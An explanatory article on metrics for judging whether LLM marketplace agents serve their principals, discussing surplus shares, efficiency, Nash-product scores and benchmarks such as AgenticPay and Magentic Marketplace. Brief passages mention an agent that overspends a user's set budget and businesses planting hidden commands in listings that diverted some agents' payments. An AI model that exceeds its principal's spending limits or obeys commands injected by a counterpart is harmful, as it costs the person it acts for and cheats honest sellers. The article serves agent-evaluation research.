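# Scoring whether a marketplace agent served its principal: welfare metrics and external validity

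## What does it mean for a trading agent to serve its principal?

A trading agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates or buys on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other party to the trade is the counterpart, which may be a person, a fixed script or another AI agent. Most of the agents that researchers now study run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, so they can take instructions and haggle in ordinary language. The principal may be a single shopper or a company as large as Walmart, which has deployed agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

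Four British regulators, responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, expect shoppers to start using AI agents. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and in a joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), they say they are preparing for "the growing availability and adoption of personal AI agents". People who let an agent shop for them need some way to tell a good agent from a bad one. Much of the evidence so far on how well agents perform comes from simulated marketplaces, where researchers invent the principals, let the agents trade and compute a score at the end.

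### One trial, from preferences to score

In an invented example, a buyer would pay at most $100 for a used bike, and the seller would accept no less than $60. These limits are their reservation prices. The example fits the rules of AgenticPay, a test environment that Liu, Gu and colleagues introduced in *From Chats to Markets* (2026).

The experimenter first writes a set of scripted preferences, so called because no actual person holds them. The buyer's agent gets the $100 figure and the seller's agent the $60 figure. Each also gets a dollar weight for every other term under discussion, such as delivery speed or a right of return. Both agents see the same photographs, product description and market context, but neither sees the other's numbers.

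In some environments the buyer's agent must then find a seller. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, it queries a catalogue and decides which businesses to message. AgenticPay's simplest tasks have no search step and pair one buyer with one seller. The two agents take turns. In each round, an agent writes a private note guessing at the counterpart's hidden limits, then sends a plain-language message and a machine-readable contract that fixes the price and all other terms. They reach a deal if both propose identical contracts before the rounds run out. A contract is invalid if it leaves either side worse off than walking away.

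Say the agents settle at $75. A formula now turns the recorded contract into a score. With the non-price terms collapsed into one figure for each side, Liu and colleagues' formulas are:

- buyer's surplus = *V* − *p* + *t*_b
- seller's surplus = *p* − *C* + *t*_s

Here *p* is the price, *V* is the buyer's value and *C* is the seller's cost. The last figure in each line is the dollar value of the other terms to that side, which is negative if they are a burden. If price is the only term to settle, the buyer's surplus is $100 − $75 = $25 and the seller's is $75 − $60 = $15. The joint surplus is their sum, $40.

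Adding the two formulas cancels the price, so any price between $60 and $100 divides the same $40. Other terms can change the total. Suppose delivering the bike would cost the seller $5 in time and petrol and is worth $12 to the buyer. A deal at $82 with delivery would give the buyer $30 and the seller $17, so both would do better than at $75 without delivery. Economists call a deal Pareto efficient when no change can help one party without hurting another. Once delivery is possible, the $75 deal without it is not Pareto efficient, and $7 of value is lost. If price is the only term to settle, the $75 deal is efficient, and so is a deal at $61 or $99.

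To put deals on a common scale, Liu and colleagues divide each side's surplus by the largest joint surplus any contract between the pair could have produced. The two fractions add up to 1 only if the agents agreed on a contract that achieves that maximum.

### Four questions about the same deal

If we again ignore delivery and assume the agent worked for the buyer, whether it served her well depends on which of four things an evaluator wants to know.

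One is how much she gained, which is $25. Dollar gains are hard to compare across tasks as different as buying a bike and leasing an apartment, so researchers often report a surplus share, which is the principal's surplus divided by a stated maximum. Her $25 is 62.5% of the joint surplus of $40. But if a second seller would have accepted $50 for an identical bike, the largest joint surplus in the market was $50, and her $25 is only 50% of that. A surplus share therefore means little unless researchers state which maximum they used.

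Another question is whether the deal wasted value. It did not, since the two sides collected all $40 on offer. But a deal can waste nothing and still do little for the buyer. At a price of $99, the two sides would also collect the full $40, and she would get only $1 of it. Liang and Xu separate the total value of a deal from how it is divided by asking when an agent creates value, when it transfers value to the counterpart, and when it destroys value through delay or by accepting a contract that loses money.

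An evaluator may also want to know whether the agent kept to the principal's limits, or constraints. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a simulation of consumer haggling, gives every buyer a budget, to mirror users who authorise an agent up to a spending cap, and forbids deals above it. A budget differs from a reservation price, which is what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose a bike is worth $100 to a buyer, but she tells her agent to spend no more than $70, perhaps because she needs the rest for rent. If the agent pays $75, it breaks her instruction, though her surplus is still $25.

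The remaining question is whether she wanted the bike at all. Preference fit is how closely the agent's choices match what the principal would choose or rank highest. She might, for example, already own a bike. Something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with real goods, when an agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already had.

| What happened | Buyer's recorded surplus | Recorded joint surplus | Limits kept? | Did she want it? |
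|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $75 | $25 | $40 of $40 | Yes | Yes |
| Deal at $99 | $1 | $40 of $40 | Yes | Yes |
| Deal at $75 with a $70 budget | $25 | $40 of $40 | No | Yes |
| Deal at $75, and she already owns a bike | $25 | $40 of $40 | Yes | No |
| No deal | $0 | $0 of $40 | Yes | Yes, and she went without |

In the fourth row, the mistake also affects the other columns. If a second bike is worth only $20 to her, she lost $55 on the purchase. The seller still gained $15, so the trade destroyed $40 of value, and the efficient outcome was no trade. Every dollar figure in the row depends on the $100 that the experimenter entered at the start. Constraints are less exposed to this problem, since an evaluator can compare a price with a budget without knowing what the bike is worth to anyone.

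Three of the four questions correspond to harms that worry consumer regulators. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It says this could lead to higher prices, actions outside the customer's instructions, and choices that do not reflect the customer's preferences. The fourth question concerns wasted value, which is harder for a customer to complain about because it consists of a better deal that nobody proposed.

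### Serving a principal and bargaining like a person

Much early work used language models as stand-ins for people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a shift toward also studying them as delegates that act for someone. The two uses call for different standards. Two people haggling over the bike might well split the difference at $80, and a good simulation of them should do the same. But a delegate that splits the difference out of habit, when it could have bought the bike for $75, costs its principal $5.

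Liang and Xu therefore judge agents by whether they "advance their principals' economic interests" rather than by comparison with human behaviour. They compare the agents with the equilibrium of a bargaining model, which is roughly what would happen if each side played its best strategy given what it knew and what it expected of the other. This benchmark is clean, but it defines interests narrowly. If the seller is a neighbour, the buyer might rather pay $80 than be thought a haggler, and then the agent that held out for $75 served her less well than the one that split the difference.

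An agent also doesn't have to be as patient or impatient as its principal. Classical bargaining theory uses a single number for patience, which represents how much the bargainer loses by waiting. Liang and Xu point out that delegation splits this number in two: the principal's actual loss from delay, and the patience she writes into the agent's prompt. A buyer who needs a bike by Monday may do better with an agent that bargains as though it had all month. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Prompted patience explained 90% of the systematic variation in surplus division produced by their design, and the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. At least for models of that generation, giving the agent the principal's own level of impatience could serve her poorly.

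Pleasant conversation is an even weaker guide to whether an agent served its principal. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which studies a seller negotiating with several buyers at once, reports that standard language models have an agreeableness bias and close many deals at the expense of surplus. A firm that judged such an agent by its agreement rate, or by how well the transcripts read, could miss that the agent had accepted a thin margin from an early bidder while a better bidder was still negotiating.

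### Serving a principal and improving the market

An agent can benefit its principal without benefiting anyone else. If the buyer's agent talks the price down from $75 to $65, the buyer gains $10, the seller loses $10, and their joint surplus is still $40. Consumer welfare, the total surplus of all buyers in a market, still rises by $10 because it leaves out sellers. An agent can also benefit its principal while reducing the market's total surplus. Suppose a rival buyer values the bike at $130, but our buyer's agent gets it by replying faster. Our buyer still gains $25, but total surplus is $30 lower than if the rival had bought the bike, because she values it $30 less.

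*Who Should Know What?* (2026) restates an old result in economics that information, too, can benefit whoever holds it without raising total welfare. A buyer's agent that discovered the seller's $60 limit could push the price down by almost $15, and all of that money would come from the seller.

Agents that each look after their own principal can leave those principals worse off as a group. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated a peer-to-peer market, in which participants sell electricity to one another. The LLM buyers kept their bids high because a small gain is better than the zero gain from a failed trade. This left nothing to restrain the sellers, who raised their asking prices and took a growing share of the surplus over time. Each purchase looks acceptable when scored alone, because the buyer still gained something from it.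 The paper links the effect to a population in which every agent used the same LLM-based bidding method, so it might not appear in a more mixed market.

*Worse Together* (2026) found a related problem outside buying and selling, in tasks where users share something such as a clinic's calendar or a group order. Across five frontier models and 77 scenarios, it compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four environments, even when the agents could talk to each other. In the personal-assistant environment, the single agent fulfilled a targeted user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

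### Two kinds of validity

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. A "buyer's gain" of $25 lacks construct validity if the buyer had no use for a second bike. Even a score that correctly measures the principal's gain can lack external validity, meaning that its results may not hold outside the test. For example, an agent that reliably gets the bike for $75 from a scripted seller may pay $90 to a man who has sold bikes for twenty years.

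## How much of the available gain did the agent win?

The simplest measure is the raw surplus in dollars, which was $25 for the buyer in the bike example. To compare tasks of different sizes, researchers can convert it to a surplus share or a shortfall, which is the stated maximum minus the principal's surplus.

The buyer's share and shortfall both depend on which maximum is used. Her share was 62.5% of the $40 joint surplus possible with the seller she dealt with, a shortfall of $15. It was 50% of the $50 joint surplus possible with the cheaper seller, a shortfall of $25. The 62.5% measures how well the agent haggled with the seller it found, while the 50% also reflects its failure to find the cheaper one. A firm testing a negotiation tool would want the 62.5%, but a shopper who sent an agent to find her a bike would care more about the 50%.

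Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, defines the maximum gain as the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices. A buyer's agent scores 1 if it pays the lowest price the seller would accept, and 0 if it pays its principal's full reservation price. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each acted as the buyer's agent, and the seller's agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Deals almost always closed, but all four models scored at or near 0, which in the bike example means paying close to $100. This is a poor result under any choice of maximum, because a buyer who pays the full reservation price gains nothing from the deal. Explicit instructions to push for the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12 and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

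To separate skill from luck, Microsoft also compared each agent's steps with those of a simple, competent negotiating policy. GPT-4.1 did badly on both process and price in 95% of the marketplace tasks. The other three models negotiated diligently but still got a poor price in about 90% of their tasks. The setup may have helped the seller, whose agent opened every negotiation with a price above the buyer's limit.

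The method of averaging can also change an agent's score. Suppose an agent wins 90% of a $10 joint surplus and 10% of a $1,000 one. Its average share is 50%, but it has won $109 of the $1,010 available, or about 11%. Averaging the shares gives both deals equal weight, which suits a researcher studying bargaining skill better than a firm adding up its savings.

### Deals that fall through

Suppose two agents each get ten tasks, and a deal that would benefit both sides is possible in every one.

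| | Deals closed | Average gain per closed deal | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 of 10 | $15 | $15.00 |
| Agent B | 5 of 10 | $25 | $12.50 |

Agent A earned its principal more money, but Agent B looks better if the evaluator averages only the closed deals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of price negotiation, that the average gain per task is the agreement rate multiplied by the average gain per closed deal. At $25 a deal, Agent B would have to close deals in six of its ten tasks to earn as much as Agent A.

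This measure counts a failed deal as zero, which is right only if the principal has no other possible deal. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Liang and Xu both assume this. In a market with several sellers, an agent might turn down a bike at $75 from one seller and then buy the same bike from another for $60. The evaluator should score that as one shopping task with a gain of $40. Scoring each conversation separately would record a failure and a success, and would penalize the agent for turning down the first seller even though doing so saved its principal money.

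Sometimes no deal is the right result. If the bike is worth $100 to the buyer and the seller won't go below $110, any price the seller accepts leaves the buyer worse off. An agent that closes at $110 loses her $10, yet the deal would count as a success if we only counted closed deals. Zhang and colleagues deliberately include such cases and report separately how often an agent agrees to a deal in them. They tested 13 LLM agents and found that frontier models closed nearly all the possible deals, so their agreement rates barely differed. The models differed much more in how much surplus they won.

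### Magentic Marketplace: finding the right seller

When an agent has many sellers to choose from, much of the gain depends on whom it buys from. Magentic Marketplace tests this with invented customers and businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. Each version comes in two sizes, with 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every customer wants one to three items and one or two other features. One sample customer asks for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

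Bansal and colleagues score each purchase with a short formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Utility is the customer's surplus. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items, so a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the restaurant takes in. The experimenters chose the multiplier of two, and a different one would change the size of every gain.

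If the flautas cost $11 on average, the meal is worth $22 to the customer. An agent that orders it for $10 at a restaurant with both features earns her $12. If it orders the same dish for $9 at a restaurant without live music, she loses $9, because the formula sets the meal's value to zero.

The main score is consumer welfare, the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases. A customer whose agent buys nothing adds zero, so failed searches lower the total. The maximum is what customers would gain if each bought from the cheapest business that met all her requirements. It uses the businesses' listed prices, whereas the bike example measured the buyer's gain against the lowest price the seller would accept. If $75 were the lowest listed price for a suitable bike, an agent that paid $75 without haggling would score 100% on Magentic's measure.

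Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing among businesses that sell the requested items. They also ran the agents with two kinds of search.

| Condition | Information available | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Random, items only | Items | At random |
| Cheapest | Items and prices | Lowest price |
| Random, items and features | Items and other features | At random among businesses that meet every requirement |
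| Optimal | Items, prices and other features | Lowest price among businesses that meet every requirement |
| Agent with perfect search | The three best matches, plus whatever the agent learns by asking | Agent decides |
| Agent with lexical search | Pages of ten results for queries the agent writes, plus whatever it learns by asking | Agent decides |

Comparing the agent with the rules helps locate the cause of a shortfall. For instance, the rule that picks the cheapest option ignores features such as live music, so it can save a customer a dollar on a meal that has no value under the formula. An agent that beats this rule has probably learned something useful by asking questions.

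With lexical search, the more realistic condition, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 all beat both the rule of picking the cheapest option and the random choice based on items alone. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 came close to the optimum. The paper lists Gemini-2.5-Flash as also coming close, while the project's blog post by Bansal and colleagues instead lists GPT-5 and the two Sonnet models.

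Results for smaller open models varied. GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search, but the open models generally did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Qwen3-14b did badly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying, and sometimes bought from one business after another with no clear basis for choosing.

#### More search results, less welfare

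Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market and found that agents did worse with more options, even though an agent can read a hundred listings faster than a person can read ten. The welfare figures below are approximate values from the blog post, where the optimum is about 2,200. The percentage drops for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the rounded figures.

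| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Drop from its own starting point | Share of optimum with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4.3% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | about 8% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | about 21% | 61% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65.4% | 27% |

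The text of the blog post gives 1,400 as GPT-5's final figure, but its chart shows about 1,100, which agrees with the paper's 44%.

GPT-4o had the smallest drop, partly because it started from a lower level. GPT-4.1 dropped further but still earned its customers more than GPT-4o at every list length for which the post gives figures. A firm that chose its agent by the size of the drop would therefore pick GPT-4o and leave its customers worse off. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its 44% may be a poor guide to how it would do with more time to think.

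Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its customers' welfare still fell. Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text an agent has to keep track of and make early offers more likely to be bad.

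Agents strongly favored early offers. In a separate experiment that tracked the order in which three proposals arrived, agents picked the first one 60% to 100% of the time. In results published for one version of the market, GPT-4o picked it every time, Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 86.7%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% when hiring contractors, a ratio of 4.5, which is well below that range.

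Accepting the first offer doesn't hurt the principal when all the offers are equally good, but it loses her money when a later one is better. A bike buyer would pay $15 more than necessary if her agent took $75 from a fast seller while a slower one was about to offer $60. The habit also makes it hard to infer the agent's preferences from its choices. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents trade off price, quality and brand, therefore requires a model to show that it doesn't simply take the first option before its choices are treated as preferences.

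Businesses in the simulation could also put false claims or hidden commands in their descriptions. This diverted payments from honest rivals with some models but had almost no effect with others.

No model in these experiments is newer than Sonnet 4.5. Bansal and colleagues repeated the findings in a 2026 talk but added no new ones. Microsoft's later test used newer models, but it paired each buyer with only one seller, so it can't show whether those models search better or still favour the first proposal.

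### Scoring against an equilibrium

Magentic's optimum works because each customer has a right answer, the cheapest suitable restaurant. Two parties haggling over hidden limits have no such answer, so Liang and Xu instead use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires each side to revise its beliefs sensibly as offers come in.

In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. An unsold unit wastes $30 and a sold one earns $30, so joint surplus is highest when the buyer orders the average demand. But a buyer who expects to sell 80 may pretend to expect 40 to pay less.

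In equilibrium, the buyer and seller agree within two rounds, and in 1.25 rounds on average. If the buyer opens, they agree in the first round. If the seller opens, the high-demand buyer accepts at once, while the low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two.

The nine models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI; Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google; and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. The study covers 9,840 negotiations. The main results come from 2,160 of them, all in self-play, where the same model represented both sides.

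| | LLM agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Joint surplus, ignoring delay (% of maximum) | 95.4% | 100% |
| Joint surplus, after the cost of delay (% of maximum) | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Liang and Xu account for delay by multiplying a gain by a discount factor once for every round after the first. A $25 gain agreed in round three counts as $20.25 with a factor of 0.9, but only $4 with a factor of 0.4. Delay alone was responsible for losing between 21% and 34% of the maximum joint surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Failed deals and poor contract terms brought the total shortfall to between 25.3% and 38.8%.

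Even before discounting, agents fell 4.56 percentage points short of the maximum. About 63% of that gap came from deals on poor terms, 24% from failed negotiations, and 12% from contracts that lost money for one side. In one of these contracts, a buyer's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161, and wrote in its private notes that the offer would leave a small profit.

Counting delay changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash both achieved 98.7% of the maximum when delay was ignored. With gains discounted for delay, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 79.3% and Qwen3-Max, the slowest of the nine, scored 50.8%. Rounds between AI agents take seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test and don't claim that real firms would lose this much. Still, the prompts stated the discount factors and told each agent to maximise its discounted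 gain, so an agent that delayed needlessly was failing at its task, even if the delay would make no difference in practice.

These are all joint scores, which don't show how much either principal got. Liang and Xu measure that by comparing the buyer's share of the joint surplus with her equilibrium share. Failed deals count as zero in the joint figures but are excluded from the shares, which makes little difference here because so few deals failed.

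| Discount factors | Buyer's actual share | Buyer's equilibrium share | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.9 | 51.5% | 51.3% | +0.2 |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 40.2% | 13.1% | +27.1 |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 70.9% | 91.4% | −20.5 |

The buyer got her largest share, 70.9%, when she was the more patient party. That was also her worst result relative to the equilibrium, in which an impatient seller gives up far more. When she was the impatient one, she got 40.2%, about three times what theory predicts. In both cases the agents split the gain more evenly than theory predicts, which helped the principal in the weaker position and cost the other one money.

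In these self-play negotiations, the same model played both buyer and seller, so every point the buyer won above the equilibrium was a point the seller lost. A high buyer share can therefore be misleading. For example, Qwen3-Max took 91.4% of the joint surplus as a buyer in self-play, but 59.1% against a GPT-5.2 seller and 61.2% against Gemini-3-Pro. When it sold to those two models, it kept only 27.3% on average. Much of its success as a buyer in self-play most likely came from facing a seller that conceded easily.

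Liang and Xu expect the broad patterns to hold in similar settings, including high agreement rates, slow bargaining and large differences between providers. They say the exact shares and rankings are specific to the model versions they tested and will need to be measured again as providers update their models.

### What could the agent have known?

A maximum that assumes full information can be unfair to an agent that lacks it. Suppose the bike is worth $100 to the buyer, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be $60 or $90. The agent can make one offer, which the seller accepts or refuses. An offer of $90 always succeeds and earns $10. An offer of $60 succeeds half the time and earns $40 when it does, for an average of $20. The agent should offer $60, even though it will lose half its deals.

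An agent that knew the seller's limit would offer exactly that amount each time and average $25. So the best possible agent without this knowledge scores 80% of the full-information maximum and closes only half of its deals. An evaluator who marked it down for either figure would be penalising it for not knowing the seller's limit.

The objection is weaker for Magentic Marketplace. Its optimum also assumes full information, but an agent can ask a restaurant what a dish costs and whether there is live music, so it is fair to blame the agent for what it loses by not asking. A seller's reservation price is harder to learn, because the seller has a strong incentive to hide it.

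Zhang and colleagues try to measure how much of an agent's shortfall comes from missing information. The agent negotiates with a program whose rules they wrote, so they know the program's hidden limit, urgency and bargaining stance. They run the same negotiations under three conditions. In the first, the agent works from the offers and messages it sees. In the second, it also gets the exact probabilities of the hidden facts, given those offers and messages. In the third, it gets the hidden facts themselves. Any improvement from the probabilities points to poor inference by the agent, and any further improvement from the facts is the value of information it didn't have. They then compare the agent with a reference policy computed from the simulator's rules, and attribute any remaining gap to poor use of what the agent knew.

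The separation is imperfect. Suppose an agent always offers $90 for the bike, even after someone tells it the odds, and earns $10. If it were told the seller's actual limit, it might start bidding correctly and average $25. The method would then attribute the whole $15 improvement to missing information, although a competent agent would have gained only $5 from learning the limit.

Scoring an agent against an equilibrium avoids assuming that it knows its counterpart's secrets, but it does assume that the counterpart plays well, and many counterparts don't. If a seller concedes too easily, an agent that takes only its equilibrium share wins less for its principal than it could have. When Liang and Xu had flagship models from different providers bargain with each other, Gemini-3-Pro won the most for its principals, with 66.7% of the joint surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. It also strayed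 furthest from the equilibrium, taking on average 21.5 percentage points more than its equilibrium share as a buyer, compared with 15.0 for Qwen3-Max and 9.5 for GPT-5.2. Closeness to equilibrium is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent served its principal, though the equilibrium is still useful for judging whether a 40% share reflects a weak agent or a weak position.

A principal who only wants to choose between two agents can avoid much of this argument. She can run both on the same tasks against the same counterparts and compare the average dollars gained per task, including failures. She needs to know the maximum possible gain only if she also wants to find out whether the better agent is good. The fairest standard is then the most that any agent could have earned from that counterpart with the information it had or could have obtained by asking. Researchers can often calculate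 that figure in a simulation, but with a human seller they can only estimate it, because nobody knows exactly how he would have responded to a different offer.

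## Does an efficient deal show that the principal was well served?

An efficient deal can still give the other side nearly all of the gain. In the bike example, delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $12 to the buyer, so the largest joint surplus is $47. Any contract with delivery that leaves neither side worse off is Pareto efficient. These contracts form the Pareto frontier, which runs from a price of $65, where the buyer gains all $47, to a price of $112, where the seller does.

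If a deal is inefficient, the buyer could have done better without making the seller worse off. But she may still be better off than she would have been with the efficient deal she would otherwise have got. For example, she gains $35 from buying a bike at $65 without delivery, but only $30 from buying the same bike at $82 with delivery.

Price only divides the joint surplus, but terms such as the length of a lease can enlarge it. Suppose each extra month is worth $40 to a landlord, who avoids searching for a new tenant, and costs the tenant $15 in lost flexibility. Each extra month then adds $25 to the joint surplus, and both are better off if the landlord cuts the rent by between $15 and $40 in exchange. The efficient lease is the longest one allowed. If flexibility were worth $60 a month to the tenant, the efficient lease would be the shortest one allowed. AgenticPay gives each term a fixed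 value of this kind, so Liu and colleagues can find the largest joint surplus by choosing the option with the highest combined value for each term.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation test adapted from business-school exercises, scores "value creation" (enlarging the total) separately from "value claiming" (winning a bigger part of it). Many other researchers want a single number that covers both.

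### What the Nash product rewards

A common choice is the Nash product, the buyer's gain multiplied by the seller's. The contract with the highest product is the Nash bargaining solution. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that John Nash derived this solution in 1950 from axioms about what two rational bargainers should agree on, and that Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same answer in 1982 from a game of alternating offers.

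| Bike deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint surplus | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $88.50 with delivery | $23.50 | $23.50 | $47 | 552 |
| $82 with delivery | $30 | $17 | $47 | 510 |
| $80 without delivery | $20 | $20 | $40 | 400 |
| $73 with delivery | $39 | $8 | $47 | 312 |
| $111 with delivery | $1 | $46 | $47 | 46 |

The product is highest when the two sides split the largest possible surplus equally. It is also higher for the $80 deal without delivery than for the $73 deal with delivery, even though the $73 deal wastes nothing and gives the buyer almost twice as much.

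An equal split is a reasonable prediction for two bargainers in equally strong positions, but many pairs are unevenly matched. In the equilibrium Liang and Xu calculated, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller gets far more than half of the gain. An agent that split the gain evenly on that buyer's behalf would score very well on the Nash product but give up a lot of her money.

Some researchers instead measure how far a deal is from the Nash solution. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) does this for negotiations between people and software agents. Like the product, this distance doesn't show which side the deal favors. An efficient bike deal that gives the buyer $33.50 is as far from the even split as one that gives the buyer $13.50.

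### AgenticPay's joint score

AgenticPay has 160 tasks, 20 for each of eight market structures. The simplest structure has one buyer, one seller and one product, and the largest has several of each. The tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, and draw on real data such as restaurant menus and New York taxi records. Liu and colleagues tested five models, with the same model playing both the buyers and the sellers in each task.

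Their main measure is GlobalScore, which builds on the Nash product. Let *b* and *s* be the buyer's and seller's gains as fractions of the largest joint surplus, and let *t* be the round in which they agree. For a valid deal:

- GlobalScore = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4*bs*)
- BuyerScore = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × *b*)

SellerScore replaces *b* with *s*. The 20 points are bonuses for reaching a deal, and the 4 scales the product so that an equal split of the full surplus scores 100. Each extra round lowers the score by 1%. A failed negotiation scores about −2.6.

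Suppose the best possible contract is worth $100 to the two sides together, and they agree in the first round.

| Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | GlobalScore | BuyerScore | SellerScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| $80 | $20 | 71.2 | 84 | 36 |
| $40 | $40 | 71.2 | 52 | 52 |
| $20 | $80 | 71.2 | 36 | 84 |

A GlobalScore of 71.2 could mean that the buyer gained $80, $40 or $20, so she can't tell from the score whether her agent served her well. The score can even fall when the agent does better for her. An agent that raised her gain from $50 to $80 by taking $30 from the seller would lower the score by 28.8 points.

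BuyerScore follows the buyer's gain, but the deal bonus distorts the score. An agent that closes a first-round deal worth nothing to the buyer scores 20, and one that walks away scores −2.6, though the buyer gains nothing either way.

The actual scores were low. In the last column, a negotiation counts as zero if it failed or if either side lost money on the contract.

| Model | GlobalScore | BuyerScore | SellerScore | Joint surplus (% of maximum) |
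|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 32.8 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 34.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 25.1 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 29% |

Up to 20 of Gemini's 42.3 points came simply from closing deals. Among contracts that the agents agreed on, the average joint surplus ranged from 57% of the maximum for InternVL3-38B to 67% for Gemini. The figures in the last column are much lower, but at most 8.2% of any model's negotiations ran out of time, so most of the difference presumably comes from contracts that left one side's principal worse off than no deal would have.

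Efficient deals were often uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the maximum joint surplus in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model. Only 8.5% of its agreements were both that efficient and reasonably even, though splits as lopsided as 72 to 28 counted as even. GPT-5.4 was that efficient in only 14.5% of its agreements, but 8.1% met both tests. So about 60% of Claude's efficient deals failed the evenness test, compared with 44% of GPT-5.4's.

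Neither percentage shows which side did better. BuyerScore and SellerScore give some indication, and Qwen's sellers did clearly better than its buyers. But because Qwen played both roles, its low BuyerScore could reflect weak buying, strong selling or both.

The ranking at the top also depends on how the experimenters value the terms. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming that each extra unit of a benefit is worth less than the one before, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini on the Nash product. The three proprietary models stayed ahead of the two open ones under every assumption tested.

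Average GlobalScores fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle with competition and with choosing partners. Part of the drop may come from how they calculate the score. In larger markets, they divide every gain by the surplus of the best possible buyer-seller pair, so an agent that negotiates perfectly with the second-best seller still scores below the maximum.

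### When the trading rules do the work

Economists also measure the efficiency of whole markets by dividing the total surplus that traders realise by the largest possible total. A high figure may be due more to the market's rules than to the agents trading in it.

The classic evidence comes from Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They studied the double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask, much as on a stock exchange. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that named prices at random, except that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. Efficiency was still close to 100%.

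Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes how the experiment came about. He was teaching a course on program trading, and his students wanted to test their trading programs against one by their teachers. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy. Sellers picked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers picked a random one between zero and their value. Twelve copies traded with about 99% efficiency, almost the same as the students had achieved by hand. They spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the bugs they found changed the result.

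His explanation starts from the three ways a market can waste value. Traders can make deals at a loss, miss profitable deals, or displace someone who would have gained more. The no-loss limit prevents deals at a loss. Repeated bidding reduces missed deals, because random bids and asks eventually meet. Giving priority to the highest bid reduces displacement, since a program that values the good at $20 can never outbid one that offers $50. With random traders, an auction that ends after one round has an expected efficiency of only 50% in the worst case, and further rounds raise this to 81%.

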